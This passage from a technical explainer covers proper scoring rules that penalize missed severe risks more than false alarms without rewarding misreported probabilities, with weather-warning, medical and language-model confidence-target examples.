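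More generally, a distortion can be undone only if it is known and invertible, as *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) points out. A weight of zero is not invertible, because the best report then gives no information about that level's probability. The distortion from the average cost is not invertible either. With the plant managers' costs, true probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 also lead to a report of 100% for "serious", so nobody could tell from the report whether the chance of catastrophe was 2% or 5%.

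Even when the reports can be corrected, the weights may have affected both what the model learned from the data and how it reports what it learned. Caplin and colleagues describe this as an open question.

The evaluator can instead apply the distortion before scoring. The system submits its honest probabilities, and the evaluator multiplies them by the weights, rescales them, and applies the outcome-weighted score. Since the evaluator has already made the best possible adjustment, the system gains nothing by making its own. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the same idea makes many other improper scores proper. Holzmann and Klar developed it for weighted scores in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016).

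When some outcomes have a weight of zero, this repaired score is proper but ignores part of the report. If only serious and catastrophic outcomes have weight, the score depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the report gives those two levels. A system that gives them 8% and 2% then scores the same as one that gives them 72% and 18%. Allen and colleagues point out that such a score assesses the forecast of how severe an event will be if it happens, but not the forecast of how likely it is to happen.

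With positive weights, the repaired score is strictly proper and can still penalise misses more. In Hoessly's example, which uses the Brier score as the base and a weight of 10 on the catastrophe, the honest report of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.47, compared with 0.59 for a report of 25% and 1.00 for a report of 0%.

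## How can unequal costs enter a score without distorting reports?

Outcome weights attach the extra penalty to the event. But the harm from a miss or a false alarm comes from a decision, such as staying when one should have left or leaving unnecessarily. A score can penalize the decisions a report leads to without giving the forecaster a reason to misstate the probabilities. The simplest case is a yes-or-no event, such as whether a leak will prove catastrophic.

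### The decision threshold and the elementary score

Suppose a needless evacuation costs F and failing to evacuate before a catastrophe costs M. If the probability of catastrophe is p, evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying has an expected cost of pM. Evacuating is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, c. It is 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and 50% if they cost the same.

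F and M are the extra costs of each error compared with the right action. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million whether or not the catastrophe happens, and prevents $10 million of harm if it does. A false alarm wastes $1 million, and a miss costs $9 million more than evacuating would have. The threshold is therefore again 10%, the cost of evacuating divided by the harm it prevents. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this model of costs to Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings.

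Dividing both costs by F + M turns them into c and 1 − c. The elementary score for threshold c charges these amounts to someone who acts whenever the report exceeds c:

| | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report above c (act) | c | 0 |
| Report at or below c (don't act) | 0 | 1 − c |

If the true probability is q, any report above c has an expected score of (1 − q)c, and any other report has q(1 − c). The first minus the second is c − q, so acting has the lower, better expected score exactly when q is above c. An honest report therefore always leads to the better action, which makes the elementary score proper. It is not strictly proper, because every report on the same side of c does equally well. With a threshold of 10% and a true probability of 30%, reports of 11% and 99% both lead to an evacuation and get the same score.

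Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no classifications, equals 1 minus twice the average elementary score for c = 50%. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy at that cutoff assumes that misses and false alarms cost the same. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used a proper score such as the Brier score.

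### Every proper score is a mixture

People who read the same forecast have different thresholds. One plant may evacuate at 2% and another at 20%. To serve them all, an evaluator can add up elementary scores, with a weight w(c) for each threshold. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below the report p has acted needlessly and pays c. If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act and pays 1 − c. The two possible scores are therefore

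S₀(p) = ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc if the event does not happen,

S₁(p) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if it does.

The honest report is best at every threshold, so it is also best for the mixture, whatever the weights. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, the mixture is strictly proper, because some of that weight lies between any dishonest report p and the honest probability q. People whose threshold c lies between p and q choose the wrong action and lose |q − c| each on average. The dishonest report therefore does worse than the honest one by the total of |q − c| w(c) over those thresholds, where w(c) is the weight on threshold c.

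Conversely, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of elementary scores, apart from amounts that don't depend on the report. For smooth scores, this follows from Jolliffe and Stephenson's slope condition, S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p). Rearranging it shows that S₀′(p) / p equals −S₁′(p) / (1 − p). This shared value is w(p), and integrating the slopes gives the two formulas above.

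Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived the integral in 1966. In 1989, Schervish recognised that it runs over decision problems with different costs, and described scoring rules as "averaging all simple two-decision problems into a single, more complicated, decision problem". *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) brought the result into statistical learning. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) identifies each proper score by its weight function, which shows what the score rewards more directly than the formula does.

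For the Brier score, S₀(p) = p² has slope 2p, so w(c) = 2 for every threshold. The Brier score is therefore twice the average elementary score when all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally. For example, a report of 0.2 for an event that happens is charged 1 − c for every c between 0.2 and 1. The total is 0.32, and twice that is the familiar 0.64. (The main text of Flores and colleagues leaves out the factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix includes it.)

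The Brier score assumes a spread of costs because it weights all decision thresholds equally. Half its weight is on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm costs more than a miss. Only a tenth is on thresholds below 10%, where a miss costs at least nine times as much as a false alarm. Another tenth is on thresholds above 90%, where a plant manager would evacuate only when almost certain of a catastrophe.

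For the logarithmic score, the same calculation gives w(c) = 1 / (c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. The score puts about as much weight on thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as on those between 1% and 10%. It therefore suits very costly misses better than the Brier score does, but it gives just as much weight to very costly false alarms.

### Asymmetric weights

To make a score reflect unequal costs, an evaluator can choose w(c) to match the thresholds that people use. The beta family of Buja and colleagues has two adjustable settings:

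w(c) ∝ c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

With α = β = 1, all thresholds get equal weight, as in the Brier score. As α and β both approach 0, the weights approach those of the logarithmic score. Unequal values of α and β tilt the weights to one side. Zhu, Zheng and Chan proposed tilted weights for medical risk models in 2024, with α = 2 and β = 8 as one example. These Beta(2,8) weights peak at a threshold of 12.5%, the weighted average threshold is 20%, and 2% of the weight is on thresholds above 50%. If the weights add up to 1, a report of 0% for an event that happens scores 0.8, while a report of 100% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.2.

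Robert Winkler proposed a different kind of asymmetric rule in 1994. The evaluator picks a reference probability r, often the base rate, and subtracts the Brier score of always reporting r from the report's Brier score. The evaluator then divides the result by r² if the report is below r and by (1 − r)² if it is above. A report of r always gets 0 and a perfect report gets −1 (lower is better). The rule gives one constant weight to thresholds below r and another to those above it. With r = 10%, thresholds below 10% get 81 times the weight of those above it.

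Hoessly's example shows what these choices do. A catastrophe has a true probability of 10%, one model reports 0% and another reports 25%. The last two columns show how much worse than the honest report each does on average, with all weights scaled to add up to 1:

| Weights on thresholds | Share below 10% | Share above 50% | Report of 0% | Report of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (half the Brier score) | 10% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.011 |
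| Beta(2,8) | 23% | 2% | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Beta(1,8) | 57% | 0.4% | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Winkler's rule, r = 10% | 90% | 6% | 0.045 | 0.001 |

The honest report of 10% is best in every row. The weights shift emphasis between thresholds, which changes only how the dishonest reports compare with each other. Outcome weighting, by contrast, made 53% the best report in the same example.

Beta(2,8) favours the model that rules out the catastrophe, and does so more strongly than the Brier score, even though it seems suited to people who fear misses. This is because 47% of its weight lies between 10% and 25%. People with thresholds in that range shouldn't act on a 10% risk, but they would if the model reported 25%. A safety engineer who prefers the report of 25% must have a threshold below 10%, so a score for that engineer needs most of its weight below 10%. The evaluator therefore has to specify how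 much worse misses are than false alarms, and compare the resulting threshold with the probabilities that the system is likely to report.

Beta weights are hard to set because they require both a typical threshold and a measure of how widely thresholds vary. Flores and colleagues object that experts can often name only the typical threshold. Even that is ambiguous, because the peak of the weights depends on the scale. The weights of Beta(2,8) peak at 12.5% when plotted against probability, but at 20% against the logarithm of the odds.

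### Limiting the Brier score to a range of thresholds

A simpler option is to ask for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, a and b, and weight all thresholds between them equally. Flores and colleagues show that this takes little more work than the ordinary Brier score. The evaluator raises any report below a to a, lowers any report above b to b, and computes the squared error. The evaluator then subtracts the squared error that a perfect report would get after the same adjustment, and divides the result by b − a.

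With a range of 5% to 20%, a report of 2% counts as 5% and a report of 60% counts as 20%. If the event happens, the report of 2% scores (0.95² − 0.80²) / 0.15 = 1.75. If it doesn't happen, the report of 60% scores (0.20² − 0.05²) / 0.15 = 0.25. The penalty for a clear miss is thus seven times that for a clear false alarm. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all reports below 5% alike and all reports above 20% alike.

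The idea answers a complaint from medicine. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued in 2017 that the Brier score does not measure the clinical usefulness of a test, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. They preferred net benefit, which is the share of patients correctly treated, minus the share needlessly treated times c / (1 − c). Flores and colleagues regenerated the simulated data behind the complaint, with a million patients, of whom 20% had the disease. Lower is better for the two Brier scores and higher is better for net benefit:

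| Test | Brier, all thresholds | Brier, 5% to 20% | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| "Well calibrated" | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
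| Severely underestimates risk | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full Brier score ranks the highly sensitive test seventh of eight, while the restricted score ranks it first. The test flags many healthy patients, which matters a great deal to someone who would treat only when the risk of disease is above 80% and very little to someone who would treat at 5%. The restricted score ranks the tests in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

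(The label "well calibrated" can't be taken literally. The four tests that overestimate, underestimate or correctly estimate risk have the same AUROC and appear to rank patients identically. A truly calibrated one would then beat the other three on any strictly proper score, but in the table the mild underestimator has the best Brier score of the four.)

The same reversal occurred with real patients. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines set the risk threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model in the usual way and tuned another to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but a better score when only thresholds from 1.66% to 3% were counted, 0.000545 against 0.000662. That makes it the better choice for prescribing tamoxifen. But a patient who wants to know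 whether her risk is 5% or 30% should not rely on it, because a score restricted to such low thresholds does not penalize a model for confusing the two.

Sometimes the costs are settled but the prevalence of the disease varies between hospitals. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, propose fixing the treatment threshold and averaging net benefit over a plausible range of prevalence. Varying the prevalence is equivalent to varying the threshold applied to the model's reports. Suppose doctors treat when the probability of disease is above 10%, and a model reports probabilities as if half of all patients had the disease. Where prevalence is 10%, doctors should treat when the model reports more than 50%. Where prevalence is 1%, they should treat only when it reports more than about 92%.

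The score spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of having the disease, because prevalence can differ by factors of ten or more. This gives a logarithmic score with reports limited to the relevant range. The score assumes that the disease looks the same everywhere and only its frequency changes.

Flores and colleagues applied this way of averaging, with equal costs, to predictions of hospital deaths. The model's AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, and AUROC doesn't measure calibration. The public data included too few African American patients for firm conclusions.

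### Confidence targets for language models

Developers of language models use the elementary score in another form when they penalise wrong answers. A user states a confidence target t, and the model either answers or says that it isn't sure. In a common version, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns

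q − (1 − q) t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when q exceeds t. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs as much as nine right answers earn.

Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t doesn't change the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A wrong answer is a false alarm at threshold t, and abstaining when the answer would have been right is a miss that forgoes 1 − t.

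Now suppose that the model instead states a confidence s along with its answer, and a program keeps the answer whenever s is at least t. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the reward is

∫₀ˢ (y − t) dt = sy − s²/2.

Doubling this gives 2sy − s², which equals y − (s − y)² because y² = y. The result is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. He, He and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and point out that the existing training method RLCR uses it as the reward. A developer who trains with RLCR therefore gives equal weight to users who want any answer and users who want near certainty.

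The identity holds only for the rescaled rewards. Averaging the original rewards gives s for a right answer and s + log(1 − s) for a wrong one. This score is also proper, but its weight on threshold c is 1 / (1 − c), and its penalty for a confident error has no limit. He and colleagues adjust between the two versions by multiplying the original rewards by (1 − t)^b. Averaging these rewards over targets gives a score with the weights of the beta family with α = 1 and β = b, so b = 1 gives the Brier-based reward.

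They also trained models to follow a target directly. An earlier attempt had failed because the training algorithm divided the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. When a batch of answers to one question receives only two different rewards, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and with it most of the information about the target. Without the division, and with b rising gradually from 0 to 1, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to adjust to the target. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% that the user asked for.

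### Scores from a cost table

The argument for the elementary score works for any number of outcomes and actions. Let C(a, j) be the cost of taking action a when outcome j occurs. For each report p, let a(p) be the action with the lowest expected cost according to p, with ties settled in a fixed order. The score is the cost of that action, C(a(p), j). If the true probabilities are q, the expected score is

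Σⱼ qⱼ C(a(p), j) ≥ Σⱼ qⱼ C(a(q), j),

because a(q) is by definition an action with the lowest expected cost under q. No report can beat the honest one, so the score is proper for every cost table, however lopsided.

The plant managers' costs are ten times higher when a forecast is too low than when it is too high. With these costs, scoring a report by its average cost made it best to falsely report 100% for "serious". Scoring the report by the cost of the best single forecast based on it removes that incentive. The honest report already leads the managers to prepare for a serious leak, so reporting 100% for "serious" has the same cost.

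All reports that lead to the same action tie, as with the elementary score. Adding a strictly proper score, even with a small weight, breaks the ties in favour of honesty. The honest report is uniquely best under the strictly proper score and among the best under the original score, so it is uniquely best under their sum.

Averaging over many cost tables can also make the score strictly proper. For yes-or-no events, every proper score can be written as such an average. Vernet, Reid and Williamson showed in 2011 that this does not extend to three or more outcomes, where no simple set of elementary scores generates all the proper ones.

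### A penalty for picking the wrong outcome

A cost table can address one complaint about the Brier score, where lower is better: a report whose top pick was wrong can beat one whose top pick was right. With three outcomes, a report of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 scores 0.653 if the first occurs, while a report of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 scores 0.520 if the second occurs. In 2025, Ahmadian and co-authors proposed adding a fixed penalty whenever the report's most probable outcome does not occur. The penalty is large enough that every right pick beats every wrong one.

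The penalty comes from the simplest cost table, in which a wrong pick costs 1 and a right pick costs 0, so adding it to the Brier or logarithmic score leaves the total strictly proper. Ahmadian (2026) gives this proof in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, correcting the one in the earlier paper, and works out how large the penalty must be. With K outcomes, the worst Brier score for a right pick is (K − 1)/K, from a report that spreads its probability evenly. The best score for a wrong pick is ½, from a near tie between two outcomes. Any penalty above the difference, (K − 2)/(2K), is enough to make every right pick score better than every wrong one. For four outcomes the difference is 0.25, while the 2025 proposal used a penalty of 0.75.

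If the evaluator counts a tie for the highest reported probability as a right pick for every tied outcome, a report that gives all outcomes equal probability never incurs the penalty. With true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that report scores better on average than the honest one once the penalty exceeds 0.093. If a tie counts as wrong for every outcome, a forecaster who believes that two outcomes are tied for most likely gains by reporting a slightly higher probability for one of them. Settling every tie by a fixed order, chosen in advance, avoids both problems.

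The penalty does little good for graded risks because it treats all wrong picks alike. The most probable level is also rarely "catastrophic", so a system can understate a 5% chance of catastrophe without changing the penalty. Evidence that the penalty helps elsewhere is also weak. When Ahmadian used penalised scores to choose between versions of image classifiers, larger penalties went with slightly better choices on ten-class problems, but the pattern was not clearly distinguishable from noise and did not appear with 47 classes. Ahmadian suggests that a full table of unequal costs would probably keep the score proper too. This follows from the cost-table argument, provided that the score uses the cost of the action with the lowest expected cost, rather than the cost of picking the most probable outcome.

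### The cost of a search

Some decisions are made in sequence, as when an engineer checks possible sources of a leak one at a time until she finds the actual source. If possible source k has probability pₖ and costs cₖ to check, checking in descending order of pₖ / cₖ minimizes the average cost. For example, a valve with a 30% chance of being the source and a checking cost of 1 comes before a tank with a 50% chance and a checking cost of 5.

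*Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a score. The possible actions are the search orders, and the score is the cost of the order that the report implies, so it is proper by the same argument as before. Since the costs of checking vary from case to case, the paper averages the score over costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. If suspect i turns out to be the source, the averaged score compares it with every other suspect j using the ratio r = pᵢ / pⱼ. Each comparison adds 3 − 2r if r is at most 1 and 1/r² if it is larger, and the total is divided by 3(K − 1), where K is the number of suspects. The averaged score is strictly proper because any error in a ratio puts two suspects in the wrong order for some costs.

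Suppose two reports both give the true source 0.3. One puts 0.5 on a single wrong suspect and 0.1 on each of two others, while the other splits the remaining 0.7 into 0.24, 0.23 and 0.23. The logarithmic score is the same for both. The search score is 0.225 for the first and 0.202 for the second, because the first so often sends the engineer to a wrong suspect before the true source.

To test the score, Flores and colleagues ranked 597 image classifiers on two medical tasks, skin lesions and retinal scans. They compared each ranking with the simulated cost of finding the right diagnosis, using realistic prices such as $383.77 to check for melanoma and $75.15 for a benign condition. A rank correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement:

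| Condition | Task | Search score | Logarithmic score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic prices | Skin | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Realistic prices | Retina | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Wrong classes' probabilities distorted | Skin | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Wrong classes' probabilities distorted | Retina | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

With realistic prices, the search score beat the logarithmic score by only 0.02. When the researchers randomly changed how confident the models were, the lead grew to 0.17 on the skin images and 0.16 on the retinal scans. The largest lead, 0.56, came on the skin images when they deliberately distorted how the models spread probability over the wrong diagnoses. The simulation assumed that every test gives a definite result, which few medical tests do.

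## How can one score reflect both severity levels and unequal costs?

Boundary weights increase the penalty for errors about severe levels, and decision thresholds can penalize a miss more than a false alarm. The two ideas can be combined because a report over ordered levels contains a yes-or-no forecast for each boundary. The ranked probability score (RPS) gives each of these forecasts a Brier score, which a combined score replaces with a proper score that matches the costs at that boundary.

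### A mixture for each boundary

Each boundary j gets its own mixture of elementary scores, with a weight wⱼ(c) on each decision threshold c. Let Sⱼ(Eⱼ, oⱼ) be the penalty from that mixture when the reported exceedance probability is Eⱼ and the outcome is oⱼ (1 if it passed the boundary, 0 if not). The combined score adds up the penalties:

score = Σⱼ Sⱼ(Eⱼ, oⱼ).

Let Qⱼ be the true exceedance probability. Adding up the expected losses from a dishonest report at each boundary shows that it does worse than honesty by

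Σⱼ ∫ |Qⱼ − c| wⱼ(c) dc,

where each integral covers the thresholds between Eⱼ and Qⱼ. This sum is never negative, so the score is proper. If every interval of thresholds has some weight at every boundary, it is zero only when all the exceedance probabilities are right. Those determine the whole report, so the score is then strictly proper.

Familiar scores are special cases:

- If wⱼ(c) = 2 everywhere, each boundary gets a Brier score and the sum is the RPS.
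- If wⱼ(c) = 2vⱼ, the sum is the RPS with a weight of vⱼ on boundary j.
- If wⱼ(c) = 1 / (c(1 − c)), each boundary gets a logarithmic score.
- If all the weight at each boundary is on one threshold, the sum has one elementary score per boundary.

Like the RPS, any such score also respects the order of the levels, because moving probability towards the level that occurred never raises the penalties, and always lowers them when every interval of thresholds has weight.

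Using the sum means assuming that costs add up across boundaries. This is reasonable if the chemical plant sends a crew at the first boundary, clears the site at the second and evacuates the neighbourhood at the third. It is less reasonable if one action makes another pointless, in which case an evaluator needs a table showing the cost of each action under each outcome.

### Penalties for tiered warnings

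Weather services have had to solve this problem because they issue warnings in tiers, and misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, proposed a score for forecasts that name a single level in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. The service chooses the boundaries between levels, a weight for each boundary, and a number α between 0 and 1. The penalty at each boundary is α times its weight for a miss and 1 − α times its weight for a false alarm. The penalty for a miss is therefore α / (1 − α) times the penalty for a false alarm at every boundary.

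Their example is a rainfall warning with boundaries at 50 mm and 100 mm, weights of 1 and 4, and α = 0.75, so a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The penalties are:

| Forecast | Up to 50 mm falls | 50–100 mm falls | Over 100 mm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

The decision threshold is 1 − α, or 25%. The best forecast is the highest level for which the probability of that level or worse exceeds 25%. The weights don't change this rule, only how much each boundary contributes when an evaluator compares forecasters.

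Taggart and colleagues applied the table to 78,713 next-day forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists had edited. By their counts, the automated system's penalties add up to 555 points and the official forecasts' to 567, a difference that was not statistically significant. But misses account for 483 of the automated system's points and only 281 of the official forecasts'.

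Calibration was part of the reason. The official forecasts scored 7% better when the team issued warnings above a probability of 34% instead of 25%, which suggests that the forecast probabilities were too high. The automated system scored 3% better with a threshold of 16%, which suggests that its probabilities were too low.

You can't tell whether a service is using the right cost ratio from its numbers of misses and false alarms. Suppose the two errors cost the same, so the warning threshold is 50%, and a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 100 incidents a 20% probability. It correctly issues no warnings, which leads to about 20 misses and no false alarms. A manager who tried to make the two counts equal would make the warnings worse.

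The framework has an optional discount for near misses. With a discount distance of 10 mm, a warning of more than 100 mm receives only half the usual false-alarm penalty if 95 mm falls. The best forecast then depends on both the chance that the rain passes the boundary and how far past it the rain might go. The evaluator also has to keep the measured rainfall, because the level alone is no longer enough to compute the penalty.

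### The flood example and the risk matrix score

A single cost ratio is often too crude. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), also from the Bureau, allows a different ratio for each level. Its example is a fictional river town whose residents judged how much worse a miss is than a false alarm at each of three river heights. They also rated the importance of the three decisions, in the ratio 1 to 3 to 10.

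| River height | Consequence | Miss compared with false alarm | Threshold | Weight | False alarm costs | Miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | A causeway floods | Equally bad | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Over 6 m | Water isolates a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The threshold determines the ratio between the two penalties, and the weight determines their size. Someone who knows the actual costs can calculate the weight by adding the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss.

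The earlier paper advised against using different ratios within one public warning service. Taggart and colleagues gave an example with three levels, which have probabilities of 16%, 68% and 16%. If the threshold is 90% at the lower boundary and 10% at the upper one, and both boundaries have the same weight, the expected penalty is 0.29 for naming the middle level and 0.23 for naming either of the others. A forecaster who must name one level would therefore do better to choose the lowest or highest, even though the middle level is the most likely.

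Taggart and Wilke avoid this problem by asking for a separate probability judgement at each severity level. The forecaster fills in a risk matrix, a grid with a column for each severity level and a row for each band of probability. In the flood example, the boundaries between bands are 20%, 25% and 50%. Suppose the river has a 45% chance of passing 3 metres and a 30% chance of passing 4 metres. The 45% chance is too low for a yellow warning, but the 30% chance is high enough for an orange one, so the town issues the orange warning.

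Each column must give an exceedance probability, the chance of a flood at "this level or worse". Suppose a town warns when any column reaches 10%, and one forecast gives moderate, severe and extreme floods a 9% chance each. If each column covered only one level, the town would not warn, even though the forecast gives a 27% chance of at least a moderate flood. Yet it would warn if another forecast gave an 11% chance of a moderate flood and no chance of anything worse. With exceedance probabilities, the town would warn in both cases.

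Each combination of a severity level and a probability threshold is a decision point, where the forecast is on either the right or the wrong side of the threshold. The flood matrix has nine decision points. The risk matrix score is the weighted sum of the elementary scores at all of them, so it is a combined score that puts weight on only a few thresholds at each boundary. The warning score is a special case that puts weight only on the decision points that affect the warning level, which in the flood example are the three in the table.

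Taggart and Wilke also argue, without a formal proof, that any score that rewards filling in the matrix honestly must essentially have this form. If they are right, the common practice of multiplying a likelihood rating by a severity rating does not give a suitable score.

### Six simulated forecasters

To test both scores, Taggart and Wilke simulated a million daily maximum temperatures. Each was the sum of a large seasonal part, a smaller part from the regional weather pattern and a still smaller local part. Six forecasters issued heat warnings based on temperatures of 35, 37 and 40°C and probability thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%. The scores gave equal weight to every relevant decision. Lower averages are better:

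| Forecaster | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the long-run climate and never warns | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |
| Also knows the seasonal part | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| Also knows the regional weather | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| Same knowledge, but uses thresholds of 5%, 20% and 40% | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
| Same knowledge, but uses thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
| Same knowledge, but picks wrong probability bands when this leaves the warning colour unchanged | 0.2175 | 0.0333 |

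Both scores reward better information and penalize misuse of the thresholds. But the two forecasters who misuse the thresholds score only about 5% worse than the honest forecaster with the same knowledge, and they still easily beat the honest forecaster who knows only the season. Under a proper score, exaggeration does not improve a forecaster's results on average, but the penalty for modest exaggeration can be small, and a short test might not detect it.

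The last forecaster gets the same warning score as the honest one despite reporting the wrong probabilities. This matters only if someone sees the probabilities as well as the colour of the warning.

The choice of weights can also change how forecasts rank. Taggart and Wilke scored rain forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in 2023. A model that issued single-number forecasts beat a policy of never warning under one set of weights but lost to it under the others. They advise services to set the weights before any evaluation and, ideally, to tell the forecasters in advance.

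### Scoring the chemical leak

The flood scheme can score an AI system's report on the chemical leak with the same mathematics. Suppose "minor or worse" has a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 1, "serious or worse" has a threshold of 0.25 and a weight of 3, and "catastrophic" has a threshold of 0.2 and a weight of 10. Report A gave the four levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, so its exceedance probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, all above their thresholds. A less alarming report of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 has exceedance probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02, all below them.

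| Level that occurs | Report A | Calmer report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 0 |
| Minor | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Serious | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 10.75 |

If nothing happens, report A has raised three false alarms, and its penalty is 0.50 + 0.75 + 2.00 = 3.25. If a catastrophe follows the calmer report, that report has missed at all three boundaries, and its penalty is 0.50 + 2.25 + 8.00 = 10.75. An RPS with the same boundary weights would give the same penalty, 14, to a report that assigned 100% to "none" before a catastrophe and to one that assigned 100% to "catastrophic" when nothing followed.

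The score penalizes misses more heavily, but exaggerating the risk doesn't improve the expected score. If the probabilities in the less alarming report are true, its expected score is 0.535, compared with 2.985 for report A, where lower is better.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that elementary scores cannot distinguish between reports on the same side of their thresholds, and this score has the same weakness. For example, a report of 0.70, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.19 puts the chance of catastrophe at 19% instead of 2%. All three of its exceedance probabilities are still below their thresholds, so it gets the same score as the 2% report whatever happens. Training a system on this score would therefore not reward it for distinguishing between the two.

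Adding a small multiple of the RPS restores strict propriety, as it does for a cost table. Suppose the multiple is 0.1 and the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Reporting those probabilities then gives an expected score of 0.567, while the report with 19% for catastrophe gives 0.571.

That is enough for strict propriety, but the score can still penalize a small error more than thirty times as heavily as a large one. For the catastrophe boundary alone, reporting 21% when the true probability is 19% crosses the 20% threshold and adds a penalty of about 0.1 on average, while reporting 19% when the true probability is 2% adds only 0.003.

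An evaluator can avoid this by spreading the weight over a range of thresholds, which also makes sense if the report's readers have different costs. Suppose the weight of 10 is spread evenly from 10% to 30%. Without the RPS term, the penalty is now 0.01 for the error from 19% to 21% and 0.56 for the error from 2% to 19%. Keeping the small RPS term makes the score strictly proper outside that range too.

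The thresholds also need rethinking for graver harms. A threshold of 20% means a missed catastrophe is only four times as bad as a false alarm, which may suit a river town that can evacuate and rebuild. With this threshold and Hoessly's 10% chance of catastrophe, a report of 0% still scores better than one of 25%. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1%, and the 25% report would score better.

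### Severity measured on a continuous scale

When severity is a number, such as tonnes of chemical released, an evaluator can put weights on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared error at each severity cutoff z by a weight w(z):

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (E(z) − o(z))² w(z) dz.

The "thresholds" in the threshold-weighted CRPS are severity cutoffs, such as 10 tonnes, rather than probabilities at which someone acts. A common choice is to set the weight w(z) to 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. This gives the same score as raising every smaller value to the cutoff, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computing the ordinary CRPS. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes software that does this for many kinds of forecast.

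Suppose a report gives equal probability to releases of 2, 8 and 30 tonnes, the cutoff is 10 tonnes, and the actual release is 4 tonnes. The score treats values below the cutoff as 10, so the forecast values become 10, 10 and 30, and the outcome becomes 10. The report gave a one-third chance that the release would exceed any given size between 10 and 30 tonnes, so its score is (1/3)² × 20, or about 2.2. Replacing the 2 and the 8 with any other values below 10 would not change the score. The score is therefore proper, but it is strictly proper only if every range of cutoffs has some weight.

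Because the weights are assigned to the cutoffs, the score also penalizes false alarms on days when nothing extreme happens. This avoids the forecaster's dilemma, in which judging forecasts only when disasters occurred rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

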